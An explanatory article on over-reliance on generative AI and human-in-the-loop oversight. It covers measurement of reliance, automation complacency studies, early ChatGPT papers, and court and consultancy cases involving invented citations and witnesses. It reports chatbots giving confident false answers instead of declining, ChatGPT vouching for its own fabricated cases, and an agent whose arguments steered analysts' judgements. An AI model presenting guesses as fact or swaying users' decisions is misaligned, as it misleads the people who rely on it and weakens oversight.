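# Over-reliance on generative AI in consequential tasks, and the case for keeping a human in the loop

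## What is over-reliance on generative AI, and what does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Over-reliance on generative AI means accepting AI output that is wrong, or accepting it unchecked without good reason. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code on request, and is most familiar as chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Students use chatbots for coursework, doctors for diagnosis, lawyers for court filings and programmers for code, and some of them act on the output without checking it. A common remedy is to keep a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve each output before it takes effect.

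In 1997, the automation researchers Parasuraman and Riley were already calling it "misuse" to rely on a machine too much and "disuse" to rely on it too little, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues recount in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025). Lists of AI risks now commonly include over-reliance. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) merges dozens of these lists into one database with 24 categories. One category is "overreliance and unsafe use", which about a third of the source documents mention. The category also includes emotional attachment to chatbots, which is a separate subject from relying on them for work.

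### Why the errors are hard to see

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow which, and builds its answers piece by piece from those patterns. Its answers are fluent whether or not they are true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of learning leads to errors even when every sentence in the training text is correct. These errors occur with facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling, which has regular patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from their name. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training.

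Later training reduces such errors without removing them. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how developers grade their models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can only help the score. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. False content that a model presents as fact, such as an invented reference, is called fabrication, though many people say "hallucination".

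Tone is a poor guide to which answers are guesses. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five models 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a key detail missing. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedges were more common in wrong answers than in right ones (25% against 11%), but 40% of the unhedged answers were also wrong. The exact share of wrong answers without a hedge is probably different for the leading chatbots, because the five were not the strongest models of 2026 and the researchers had instructed them to answer "accurately and concisely", which may discourage hedging.

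A search engine returns several sources, and a reader who opens two of them may notice that they disagree. A chatbot gives one answer, and even when it includes links, the reader sees a finished summary first and has to look for any disagreement. Checking takes effort, and Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu report in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, their 2024 review of about 50 papers for Microsoft, that users often treat the fluency, length and speed of an output as signs of its accuracy instead of checking it.

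### Reliance, trust and frequent use

Under-reliance, the opposite mistake, means rejecting or ignoring correct AI output. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct output and rejecting incorrect output. These terms describe what people do, while trust is what they believe about the system. Even reference works mix up reliance and trust. For example, *Over- or under-reliance risk for AI*, an entry in IBM's catalogue of AI risks, explains over-reliance as putting too much trust in a model.

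The difference matters because people can rely on a system they do not trust. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people may use an output to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it. Social pressure can have the same effect. In a Euronews (2025) report on a survey of employees, one of the people behind the survey said that workers feel almost pressured to use AI for fear of falling behind competitors.

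Over-reliance depends on whether people check AI's output, not on how often they use it. In a survey of US engineers reported by Allwork.Space (2026), 86% used AI, but only 6% trusted its results without verification. About half checked the output with quick hand calculations. An engineer who uses a chatbot forty times a day and checks its answers is less over-reliant than a colleague who asks it one question a month and copies the answer into a design.

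Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish over-reliance, which happens in a single instance, from overdependence, a settled habit of giving AI tasks one could do oneself. Even if every output is correct, overdependence can lead to deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse. To detect deskilling, researchers have to measure unassisted performance, meaning how well a person does the task after the AI is gone.

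### Measuring reliance: 100 answers

Suppose a user puts 100 questions to a chatbot. It gets 90 right and 10 wrong, and the user decides which answers to accept.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90 right answers | 88 | 2 (under-reliance) |
| 10 wrong answers | 8 (over-reliance) | 2 |

The user accepted 96% of the answers, including 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The acceptance rate alone does not show this problem, because 96% sounds reasonable for a chatbot this accurate. The number of good decisions does not show it either. The user made 90 good decisions, by accepting 88 right answers and rejecting 2 wrong ones, but someone who accepted all 100 answers unread would also have made 90.

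To tell these two people apart, we need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. The user accepted 98% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, a gap of 18 percentage points. The gap would be 0 for someone who accepts everything and 100 for a perfect judge. The user's checking reduced the error rate among accepted answers from 10% to a little over 8%, but two good answers were rejected. That reduction may justify the checking and the lost answers for drug doses, but not for film recommendations.

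The acceptance rate also depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If a chatbot that gets 99 answers in 100 right replaces the old one and the user's two rates stay the same, acceptance rises to about 98%, although the user is no better at catching mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that people who accept everything from an accurate system may perform well while merely complying. Better chatbots also make it harder to estimate the important rate, which is how often the user accepts wrong answers, because a tester needs a thousand answers from the new chatbot to collect ten wrong ones.

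Some researchers skip the two rates and look for complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Passi and colleagues consider this test more practical but less detailed.

This scoring requires an answer key, and it can be unfair to the user. In an example from Fok and Weld, repeated by Passi and colleagues, a person is right 60% of the time at some task and the AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts an AI answer that happens to be wrong, scoring by outcome counts this as a failure, though most people would call the decision sensible. The reverse happens when someone accepts an answer unread, with no idea how good the system is, and the answer happens to be right. This is why the definition of over-reliance has two parts. Experimenters mostly count accepted wrong answers because they can measure those. Asking whether the person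 had a good reason to accept is a better way to judge them, but it requires evidence about how they decided. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) also criticizes outcome measures because they cannot separate reasoned reliance from blind compliance.

Some decisions have no single correct answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic released in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work through a dataset with an AI agent. At each of several decisions, the agent argued for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. On the analytical decisions, the analysts took the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Since both options were defensible, nobody accepted a wrong answer, but it is still fair to ask whose judgement settled the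 matter. When the analysts had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points.

### Complacency, bias and two kinds of error

Research on cockpits and control rooms supplies four more terms. Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually because it has been reliable. Suppose a bookkeeper starts checking every figure in a chatbot's summaries against the ledger in January, finds no errors for weeks, and has stopped checking by April. This is complacency if the chatbot still makes occasional expensive mistakes. Checking less can be justified, though, because a system that makes fewer errors needs less monitoring.

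Automation bias is using a machine's advice as a substitute for finding and weighing evidence oneself. It concerns how people make decisions more than how they monitor the machine, though it often occurs alongside lapses in monitoring. A doctor who types in a patient's symptoms, reads a plausible diagnosis and stops asking the patient questions shows automation bias, even if the diagnosis turns out to be correct.

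Over-reliance can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice from a machine, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. As an example of the first, Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases, all generated by a language model. An omission could occur when a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks for the risky clauses. The chatbot lists four and leaves out a fifth, and the tenant signs. Every statement in the output may be true, and the tenant could check all four clauses against the lease and still miss the fifth, which only a reading of the whole document would reveal. Omissions also fit awkwardly into the table of 100 answers, because an incomplete list has to be counted as wrong even though it, like many chatbot outputs, is partly right.

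### Which tasks are consequential?

A consequential task is one in which an uncaught error can seriously harm someone's health, money, rights, education or safety. The size of the harm matters most, but it also matters whether the harm can be undone and who bears it. Unlike an injection, a wrong figure in a draft budget can be corrected at the next meeting. Someone who asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe takes the risk themselves, but a caseworker who uses one to draft a refusal of benefits puts the risk on an applicant who never agreed to it and may never know about it. The same type of task can be trivial or consequential depending on the circumstances. Translating a menu is usually trivial, for example, but a mistake could seriously harm a diner with a nut allergy.

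Student essays are harder to classify. A chatbot's wrong date in a weekly practice essay is not consequential, because the student loses only a mark and a tutor can correct the mistake in the next class. An invented reference in a final dissertation could lose the student a degree, which is consequential. But the bigger worry is that a student can hand in a chatbot's text with no errors in it and still learn nothing. A definition based on uncaught errors does not cover this, and stretching it would make nearly all schoolwork consequential. It seems better to treat lost learning as a separate harm, which shows up when students work without AI. For a nursing student, lost learning could easily be more serious than an uncaught error, because future patients would be affected.

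### In the loop, on the loop, or absent

An ordinary chatbot conversation has a human in the loop by default, because the text has no effect until somebody copies, sends or acts on it. This changes with an AI agent, which uses tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human input. For example, a shop might use an agent to answer complaints. If an employee must approve each reply before it is sent, there is a human in the loop. If the agent sends the replies itself while an employee watches and can step in, the employee is on the loop. If nobody checks the replies until a customer complains about one, there is no supervision.

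People move between these arrangements as they get used to a system. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes how experienced users of Claude Code, a programming agent, shift from approving each action (in the loop) to letting it run and interrupting more often when something looks unusual (on the loop).

Putting a person in either position does not guarantee that they catch errors. As Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". Supervision is meaningful when the supervisor can detect errors, has the authority to change the outcome, and has the time and motive to do so. If someone approves the output but cannot or does not check it, supervision is nominal. The two can look alike from the outside. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode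 is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it submits. People who click without reading would produce a 97% approval rate, but so would careful people whose agent seldom asks for anything dangerous.

### How often do people use AI output unchecked?

Most of the available figures come from surveys in which people describe their own habits. In a poll of over 1,000 employed US adults, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026), 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. The company behind the poll sells an AI résumé builder. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) is more reliable, with a sample recruited to represent employed US adults. Its 1,106 respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and 6% with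 no changes at all. But light editing doesn't necessarily mean over-reliance, since a worker may read a page closely and find nothing to fix. The survey that Euronews covered measures over-reliance more directly because its question was about consequences. In that survey, 56% of employees said they had made mistakes at work by using AI without checking the facts afterwards.

Data on observed behaviour is scarcer. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026 and compared those that produced a finished item, such as a document or a piece of code, with those that did not. Users in the first group gave more detailed instructions at the start, but the share who checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower and the share who questioned the model's reasoning was 3.1 points lower. The polished output may have made them less careful.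 They may equally have run the code or shown the draft to a colleague, which a chat log does not record.

For *How people check Claude's work*, Anthropic asked 129 people how they check Claude's output. They usually compared it with something outside the conversation. Their biggest obstacle was not knowing the subject well enough.

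## What did the first papers on ChatGPT warn of, and has it happened?

Most of the first academic papers on ChatGPT were about cheating. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and within weeks university teachers worried that students would hand in its essays as their own. Some of these papers also warned that people would accept what a chatbot told them without checking it. Two early papers are worth reading closely because their authors let ChatGPT write much of the text and then had to decide what to do about its mistakes.

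### The paper that ChatGPT mostly wrote

Cotton, Cotton and Shipway (2023), in *Chatting and cheating*, set out the opportunities and risks of ChatGPT for universities. The first several pages read like an ordinary, slightly bland article on education policy. In the discussion, they reveal that ChatGPT wrote everything before that section except the subheadings and references. They typed in questions, pasted the answers into a manuscript and arranged them roughly in the order ChatGPT suggested. One prompt asked for witty titles, so ChatGPT probably wrote the title too.

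ChatGPT had also supplied references, all of them "plausible but entirely fictional", so Cotton and colleagues removed them and added real ones where the text needed them. Writers normally read a source before making a claim based on it, but here the claim came first and a person then looked for a source to support it. A reader who sees a citation after a sentence will assume that the sentence came from that source.

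At least one mistake stayed in. The second sentence of the introduction dates ChatGPT to 2021, while the authors give the correct date, November 2022, later in the part they wrote themselves. Both dates are in the accepted manuscript, so neither the three authors nor the journal's review removed the error. The authors may have kept it on purpose as an example of ChatGPT's writing, but they never mention it, and an oversight seems more likely. They knew that ChatGPT invented references, so they dealt with those, but they had no similar reason to check a date in the middle of a fluent sentence. The mistake did no harm, but the same manuscript includes ChatGPT's advice to look for factual errors when trying to spot machine-written essays.

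One of the first papers on ChatGPT thanked it in the acknowledgements, after its writers had considered naming it as a co-author. They decided against this because ChatGPT could not agree to the submission, approve the final text or, more importantly, take responsibility for the contents. Accountability has since become one of the main arguments for requiring a human to approve AI output, and a later section examines whether that argument holds.

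Cotton and colleagues also collected evidence on how well people notice work that a student did not write. In one study from before ChatGPT, a researcher bought 26 assignments from ghostwriters and had them marked. The markers had no reason to be suspicious, and they flagged none of them. In another, seven markers knew that some of the essays were bought, and they identified the bought ones 62% of the time. The ghostwriters were human, and the studies were small and differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough. Still, like the story of the wrong date, it suggests that readers find much less when nobody has told them what to look for.

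### ChatGPT against nuclear medicine students

Geoffrey Currie teaches nuclear medicine, the use of radioactive substances to diagnose and treat disease, at Charles Sturt University in Australia. In *ChatGPT in Nuclear Medicine Education*, Currie and Barry (2023) gave ChatGPT the exams and assignments from eight second- and third-year subjects and had markers score its answers by the usual criteria. It averaged 31.7% on two calculation exams, while students averaged 67.3%. It failed all six written assignments, averaging 38.9% against the students' 67.2%. It came much closer on the eight written exams (51% against 57.4%) and beat the class average in three, where the material was general or well established.

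The calculation errors are the most instructive. The activity of a radioactive dose falls over time according to

$$A = A_0 e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $A_0$ is the activity at the start, $\lambda$ is a constant for the substance and $t$ is the time elapsed. Technetium-99m, a common tracer for scans, loses half its activity in about six hours. On several questions that involved hours of delay, ChatGPT began by "assuming no decay". Over six hours, this assumption would make the dose look twice as strong as it is. When the researchers told it to include the decay, it still got the answer wrong.

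ChatGPT did better when the question was about the concentration of a drug in the body, which follows $C = C_0 e^{-kt}$, the same equation as before with different letters. A teacher can reasonably infer that a student who can solve one can solve the other, but that inference failed with ChatGPT. It also earned 92.7% of the marks on short pharmacology calculations and none on the complex ones. Someone who had found it reliable on a few short problems would have wrongly expected it to be reliable on the complex ones.

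The markers knew they were marking ChatGPT's work, which may have made them harsher. That might explain the six-point gap on the written exams, but hardly the 28-point gap on the assignments. ChatGPT's assignments were well under the required length, with shallow research and some invented references.

Currie and Barry concluded from these results that there was no danger of students graduating without the knowledge to practise safely, because a student who relied on ChatGPT would not pass. Even at the time, the results supported this conclusion better for assignments than for exams. In the first clinical subject, ChatGPT scored 72.5%, above the class average of 66.8%. The conclusion also depended entirely on ChatGPT being bad at the work, and the researchers expected that GPT-4, the next model, could be a bigger problem.

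### The reactor that made electricity

Currie's other paper from that year, *Academic integrity and artificial intelligence* (Currie, 2023), is a longer commentary whose middle section reproduces ChatGPT's answers to a series of headings word for word. When Currie asked for examples of how researchers might misuse ChatGPT, the third of its ten answers was "Over-reliance on automation", with the advice that researchers should always verify the text it generates. This is the paper's most explicit warning about over-reliance, but ChatGPT wrote it, so it should not be quoted as Currie's own. The advice is sound, though ChatGPT gave similar advice about nearly any use of itself.

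Currie asked ChatGPT how OPAL, a research reactor near Sydney that produces medical isotopes, works. The answer gave the correct location, operator and type of fuel, but then described a pressurised cooling system feeding steam generators that make electricity to power the site. OPAL has no such system and generates no electricity. It is an open pool of water, as its name (Open Pool Australian Lightwater) indicates, and the same answer included praise for the open pool design. A reactor engineer would notice the contradiction at once, but a first-year student would probably copy down the part about steam generators, because most people think reactors work that way.

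Currie sorted such mistakes into kinds, borrowing most of the names from psychiatry.

| Currie's term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A plausible answer that is false | A clinical use of nuclear medicine that does not exist |
| Delusion | Wrong information | Ultrasound described as electromagnetic radiation |
| Confabulation | Invented evidence | Fake citations, images or data |
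| Illusion | A mix-up of similar things | One kind of internal radiation therapy described as another |
| Delirium | A confused or misdirected answer | An account of therapy in reply to a question about diagnosis |
| Extrapolation | A logical but false extension of known facts | OPAL generating electricity |
| Miscalculation | A wrong result from the right equation and values | An error in a decay calculation |

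The categories overlap, and the first two are hard to tell apart. But they help explain why "check the output" is such vague advice. A reader can catch a fake citation by looking it up, and a miscalculation by redoing the sum. An extrapolation is harder to catch, because the reader has to know where the general rule fails, and someone who knew that might not have asked.

People also publish unchecked claims without a chatbot's help. In a passage he wrote himself, Currie states that GPT-4 has 100 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI has never published a figure, and this one had been circulating as a rumour. It passed review, as did Cotton and colleagues' wrong date. A fair test would compare chatbots' errors with those people make in the same kind of writing, and neither paper attempts this.

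### Currie's two best arguments

Currie argues that ChatGPT's errors are likely to reinforce misinformation among students, because people learning a subject are the least able to recognise mistakes in it. This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes that users will do the checking, since the people a chatbot can help most are also the least able to judge its help. The Claude users whom Anthropic surveyed named the same obstacle. Currie does think the errors could be useful in teaching, if teachers ask students to find what is wrong with a chatbot's answer.

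He also argues that a person who relies on ChatGPT for writing has to check every sentence, which may defeat the purpose, because people often turn to it when they are short of time. Suppose a student has three hours left for an essay of 80 sentences. At three minutes a sentence, checking alone would take four hours, so the student will submit the essay unchecked or check only a few sentences.

This argument is weaker for some tasks than Currie suggests. Finding a relevant court decision can take an afternoon, while confirming that it exists can take two minutes, so a lawyer who checks a chatbot's suggestions can still save a lot of time. The argument is strongest for summaries and reports, where each sentence can contain a different error and the only complete check is to read the material that the summary was meant to replace.

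The papers by Currie and by Cotton and colleagues demonstrate what ChatGPT could write and comment on academic integrity. Neither measured reliance, since nobody in them had to decide whether to accept an answer. In the previous section's example of 100 chatbot answers, Currie and Barry's scores help to estimate how many answers are wrong, but not how many of the wrong ones a person would accept. The claims about users are predictions. Some need controlled trials to test them, including the ones on learning that a later section covers, but the prediction about invented references was soon tested publicly in the courts.

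### How much better are the models now?

Currie and Barry's scores belong to GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT of early 2023, and are almost no guide to current systems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. The model got 49 right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, until the researchers found that the errors were in the human solutions. Undergraduate decay problems are far easier, so a student who copies from a current model should have little trouble passing Currie and Barry's calculation exams, and their reassurance about unsafe graduates no longer holds.

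Models have improved less evenly at declining to answer questions they would otherwise get wrong. Currie cites colleagues who thought this mattered more than exam scores, because physicians have to recognise when they do not know something. In autumn 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis took the factual questions that leading models failed to answer correctly and measured how often each model had given a wrong answer instead of declining. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at their maximum effort settings. It was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

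The 59% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is the share of questions it guessed wrong on, out of those it didn't answer correctly, not out of all questions. If a model answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 20, it gives about 12 wrong answers and declines 8 times. At a rate of 4%, it would give about one wrong answer. So two models that know equally much can differ greatly in how many errors the user has to find, and a user who sees mostly correct answers may not notice which kind of model they have.

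### Invented cases in court

Court filings are a good place to look for unchecked AI output because they cite sources and opposing lawyers are paid to find fault with them. The best-known early case is Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline, which involved the six nonexistent decisions mentioned in the previous section. According to Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers used ChatGPT to check them, stood by them, and produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

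The lawyers should have looked the cases up before filing. One of them told the judge that he "did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases", as Neumeister reported in *Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them* (2023). In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they kept defending the filing after the problem came up. They also had to write to their client and to every judge named on a fake opinion. In a later case described in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a New York judge pointed out that such filings also waste the opposing party's money and the court's time, and may damage the reputations of the judges they falsely name.

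At the time, the programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to deter other lawyers, an assumption he later called naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), a blog post about Charlotin's database. The database had 206 cases in July 2025, as NPR (2025) reported, and 1,455 by 17 May 2026. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. That is an average of five new entries a day since May. Vaquill also counted the American entries that involve a lawyer: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026. People who represented themselves account for more, with 885 of the 1,492 American entries, and they could rarely be expected to know how to check a citation.

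Invented references have reached consequential documents, as the early papers suggested they might. The database can't be used to work out how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, or how many contain inventions that no one noticed. If the number of AI-assisted filings rose from 10,000 to 500,000 and the number of bad ones from 100 to 1,000, the database could grow tenfold while the error rate fell from 1% to 0.2%. Judges and opponents also now know what to look for, which would raise the count even if lawyers' behavior had not changed. The entries vary in seriousness, and some record only a warning. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers.

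UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which AI research tools made for lawyers hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. These tools retrieve documents before answering, and their makers had sold them as safer than a general chatbot. The rates are probably out of date because the systems have changed since. They also cover only the tools' output, and there is still no figure for the share of errors that lawyers catch before filing.

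Ignorance explains fewer and fewer of these cases. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who led the subcommittee on AI at his own firm, which had a policy on using the technology and had given training to over 200 members of staff. When someone told him that his quotations were invented, he filed a correction that only removed the quotation marks, and what he had written about the cases was still wrong. Because the cases were real, searching for their names would not have revealed the errors, and somebody would have had to read the decisions to correct them. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not sanction the firm.

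### Invented witnesses in a murder appeal

The clearest case of 2026 went beyond citations to invented testimony. Oscar Renee Sandoval, who was serving a life sentence, was appealing his conviction for the murder of his children's mother. His lawyer, Stephen Aarons, used ChatGPT to prepare the main brief from a computer-generated trial transcript and other case materials. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that Aarons presumed ChatGPT would produce "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed with New Mexico's Supreme Court contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, including police officers.

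Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) reports that, according to the court's order, the brief included four invented witnesses, attributed false testimony to three other people, and misrepresented two of the court's own earlier decisions. Aarons admitted that he had not verified the facts or the law before he signed it. He said he had not understood how far AI could invent facts, but the justices found this hard to believe after three years of news stories about the problem.

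This case illustrates Currie's argument about time. A lawyer can quickly check in a legal database whether a cited decision exists, but no database lists what witnesses said at one trial in New Mexico. The only way to check the summary was to read the transcript, which the summary was meant to save Aarons from doing. Including the source document in the conversation did not prevent the inventions, although many users consider it a safeguard.

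The court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000, barred him from appearing before it while disciplinary proceedings were pending and referred him to the disciplinary board. It also threw out all the briefs in the appeal and appointed a public defender to start again, so his client, Sandoval, who was serving a life sentence, had to wait longer for a decision. Aarons had not told Sandoval that the brief was false or that the court was considering sanctions. Sandoval had no part in the decision to use ChatGPT and no practical way to check what it wrote.

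### When the next reader doesn't check either

In Mata and in the New Mexico appeal, somebody caught the fabrications before the court relied on them. That partly reflects how such cases come to light, and it may make courts look more reliable than they are. In a Georgia murder case, the trial judge's order denying a new trial cited at least five cases that do not exist, and at least five more citations did not support the points made. The judge had apparently copied the nonexistent cases from the prosecutor's draft, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026). The prosecutor and the judge had both signed the text, but the problem surfaced only when the state's Supreme Court heard the appeal. The defendant, who had been refused a new trial, had the most to lose.

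The opposing lawyer normally has the strongest motive to check the other side's arguments, but opponents use chatbots too. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, June 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI for their arguments.

Outside the courts, there may be no opponent to check the references. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm delivered a report, costing about A$440,000, to the government's employment department on the automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report, which the department published in July, cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's staff should have checked these before delivery, and the department's officials could have checked them before publication. Neither has fully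 explained in public why they did not. Checking footnotes is dull, and each may have assumed the other had done it.

Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors after noticing that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Deloitte then issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood. Taxpayers covered the rest of the fee, and Rudge was not paid for his checking. Consultancy reports have no database like Charlotin's for court decisions, and most never reach a reader who knows which books the cited authors have written.

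## Why do people check less when a machine is usually right?

Decades before ChatGPT, psychologists were studying why people stop checking machines, mostly in factories and cockpits. When a machine is usually right, most checks find nothing, and people have other things to do, so checking less can be sensible. But people also check less even when an error would be very serious, and they often miss the few errors the machine makes.

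### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), describes a designer of industrial plants who thinks human operators are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operators are left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Usually they have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

People are bad at watching for rare problems. Bainbridge cites experiments by Mackworth in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down the readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a later commentary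 by psychologists, argues that perfect vigilance is impossible.

Taking over is difficult because operators' skills fade while the machine does the work, so a formerly experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. They also lack a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Emergencies also usually involve something unusual, which takes more skill to handle than normal running. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automatic systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the most spending on training. A later section covers the evidence on loss of skill.

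Bainbridge also describes a problem that practice would not solve, and calls it an "impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot redo the computer's work in the time available, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why it should rely on that judgement to decide which results are acceptable.

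Bainbridge's paper contains no new experiment, and some of its evidence is anecdotal. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. If anything, those operators were relying too little on the machine.

### Two people out of three faults

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether steady automation makes people worse at catching its failures. In four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator, forty people steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for faults. The routine missed some faults, which the participants were supposed to catch.

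For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of faults, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught about a third of the faults it missed, while people with the variable routine caught about four fifths. Some of the people in the constant groups had a routine that missed nearly half of all faults, so the effect does not require an excellent machine.

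In a second experiment, people only had to watch for faults, and they did it very well whether the automation was constant or variable. This may not contradict Bainbridge's claim about vigilance, because the simulator produced several faults every few minutes, far more than a plant operator sees, and the sessions lasted only half an hour. The result does show that participants in the first experiment could have seen the faults. They were busy steering and managing fuel, and they had stopped looking. Most people who use a chatbot at work also have other tasks besides checking it.

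### Ignoring a gauge that is always right

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied bad advice as well as missed faults. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half with a computer aid and half with instruments alone. The researchers told everyone that the instruments were 100% reliable. The computer was very reliable but not perfect.

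When the computer failed to mention an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time (an error of omission), while students with only the instruments missed 3% of the same events. When the computer recommended an action that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time (an error of commission). They didn't need special expertise to catch these mistakes, because the correct information was on their screen and they knew it was correct. Skitka and colleagues thought that cues from a machine make people less likely to put effort into looking for other information.

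The participants were students in a simulator, where mistakes could not kill anyone. But professionals make these errors too. In a 1997 study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots made omission errors 55% of the time.

### How much does wrong advice add?

Long before chatbots, medicine had computer aids such as programs that interpret heart tracings or warn about drug interactions. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies from medicine, aviation and other fields. In most of them, people did better overall with a computer's help, though the aids also introduced new errors.

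Four of the medical studies were similar enough to combine. Goddard's doctoral thesis, which contains the full analysis, compares people who received wrong advice from a computer with people who judged the same kind of case without it. Those who received the wrong advice made 231 wrong decisions out of 427 (54%), compared with 172 out of 407 (42%) for those who did not. Weighting the studies in the usual way, Goddard estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

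Counting accepted wrong answers overstates over-reliance, because many of the people who agreed with the computer's mistakes would have made the same mistakes alone. In these studies, wrong advice raised the rate of such mistakes by about 12 percentage points, from 42% to 54%. Three of the four studies were about reading heart tracings, so the figure may not apply to other tasks.

Some studies avoid this problem by recording people's answers before and after they see the advice. In four of these, people changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases, but they also corrected some wrong answers. In one study of diagnosis, doctors switched from a wrong answer to the correct one in 12% of cases and from the correct answer to a wrong one in 6%. In another, clinicians' accuracy rose from 29% to 50% with an information system, though it led them to abandon a correct answer 7% of the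 time. Average accuracy improved in both studies, so a hospital that tracked only the average might never notice the new errors.

Over-reliance on machines can harm patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

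### Where attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) argues that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both depend on where people direct their attention. For example, a pharmacist approving prescriptions may pay less attention to dangerous combinations if software has already screened for them.

1. The software has been right for weeks, so the pharmacist becomes inclined to check it less. How strong this inclination is depends on the software's record and on the pharmacist's own attitudes to technology.
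2. The phone rings and customers are waiting. These tasks need attention now, and the prescriptions seem safe, so the pharmacist spends less time on the patients' records.
3. The pharmacist either does not open a record or opens it and fails to take in what it contains.
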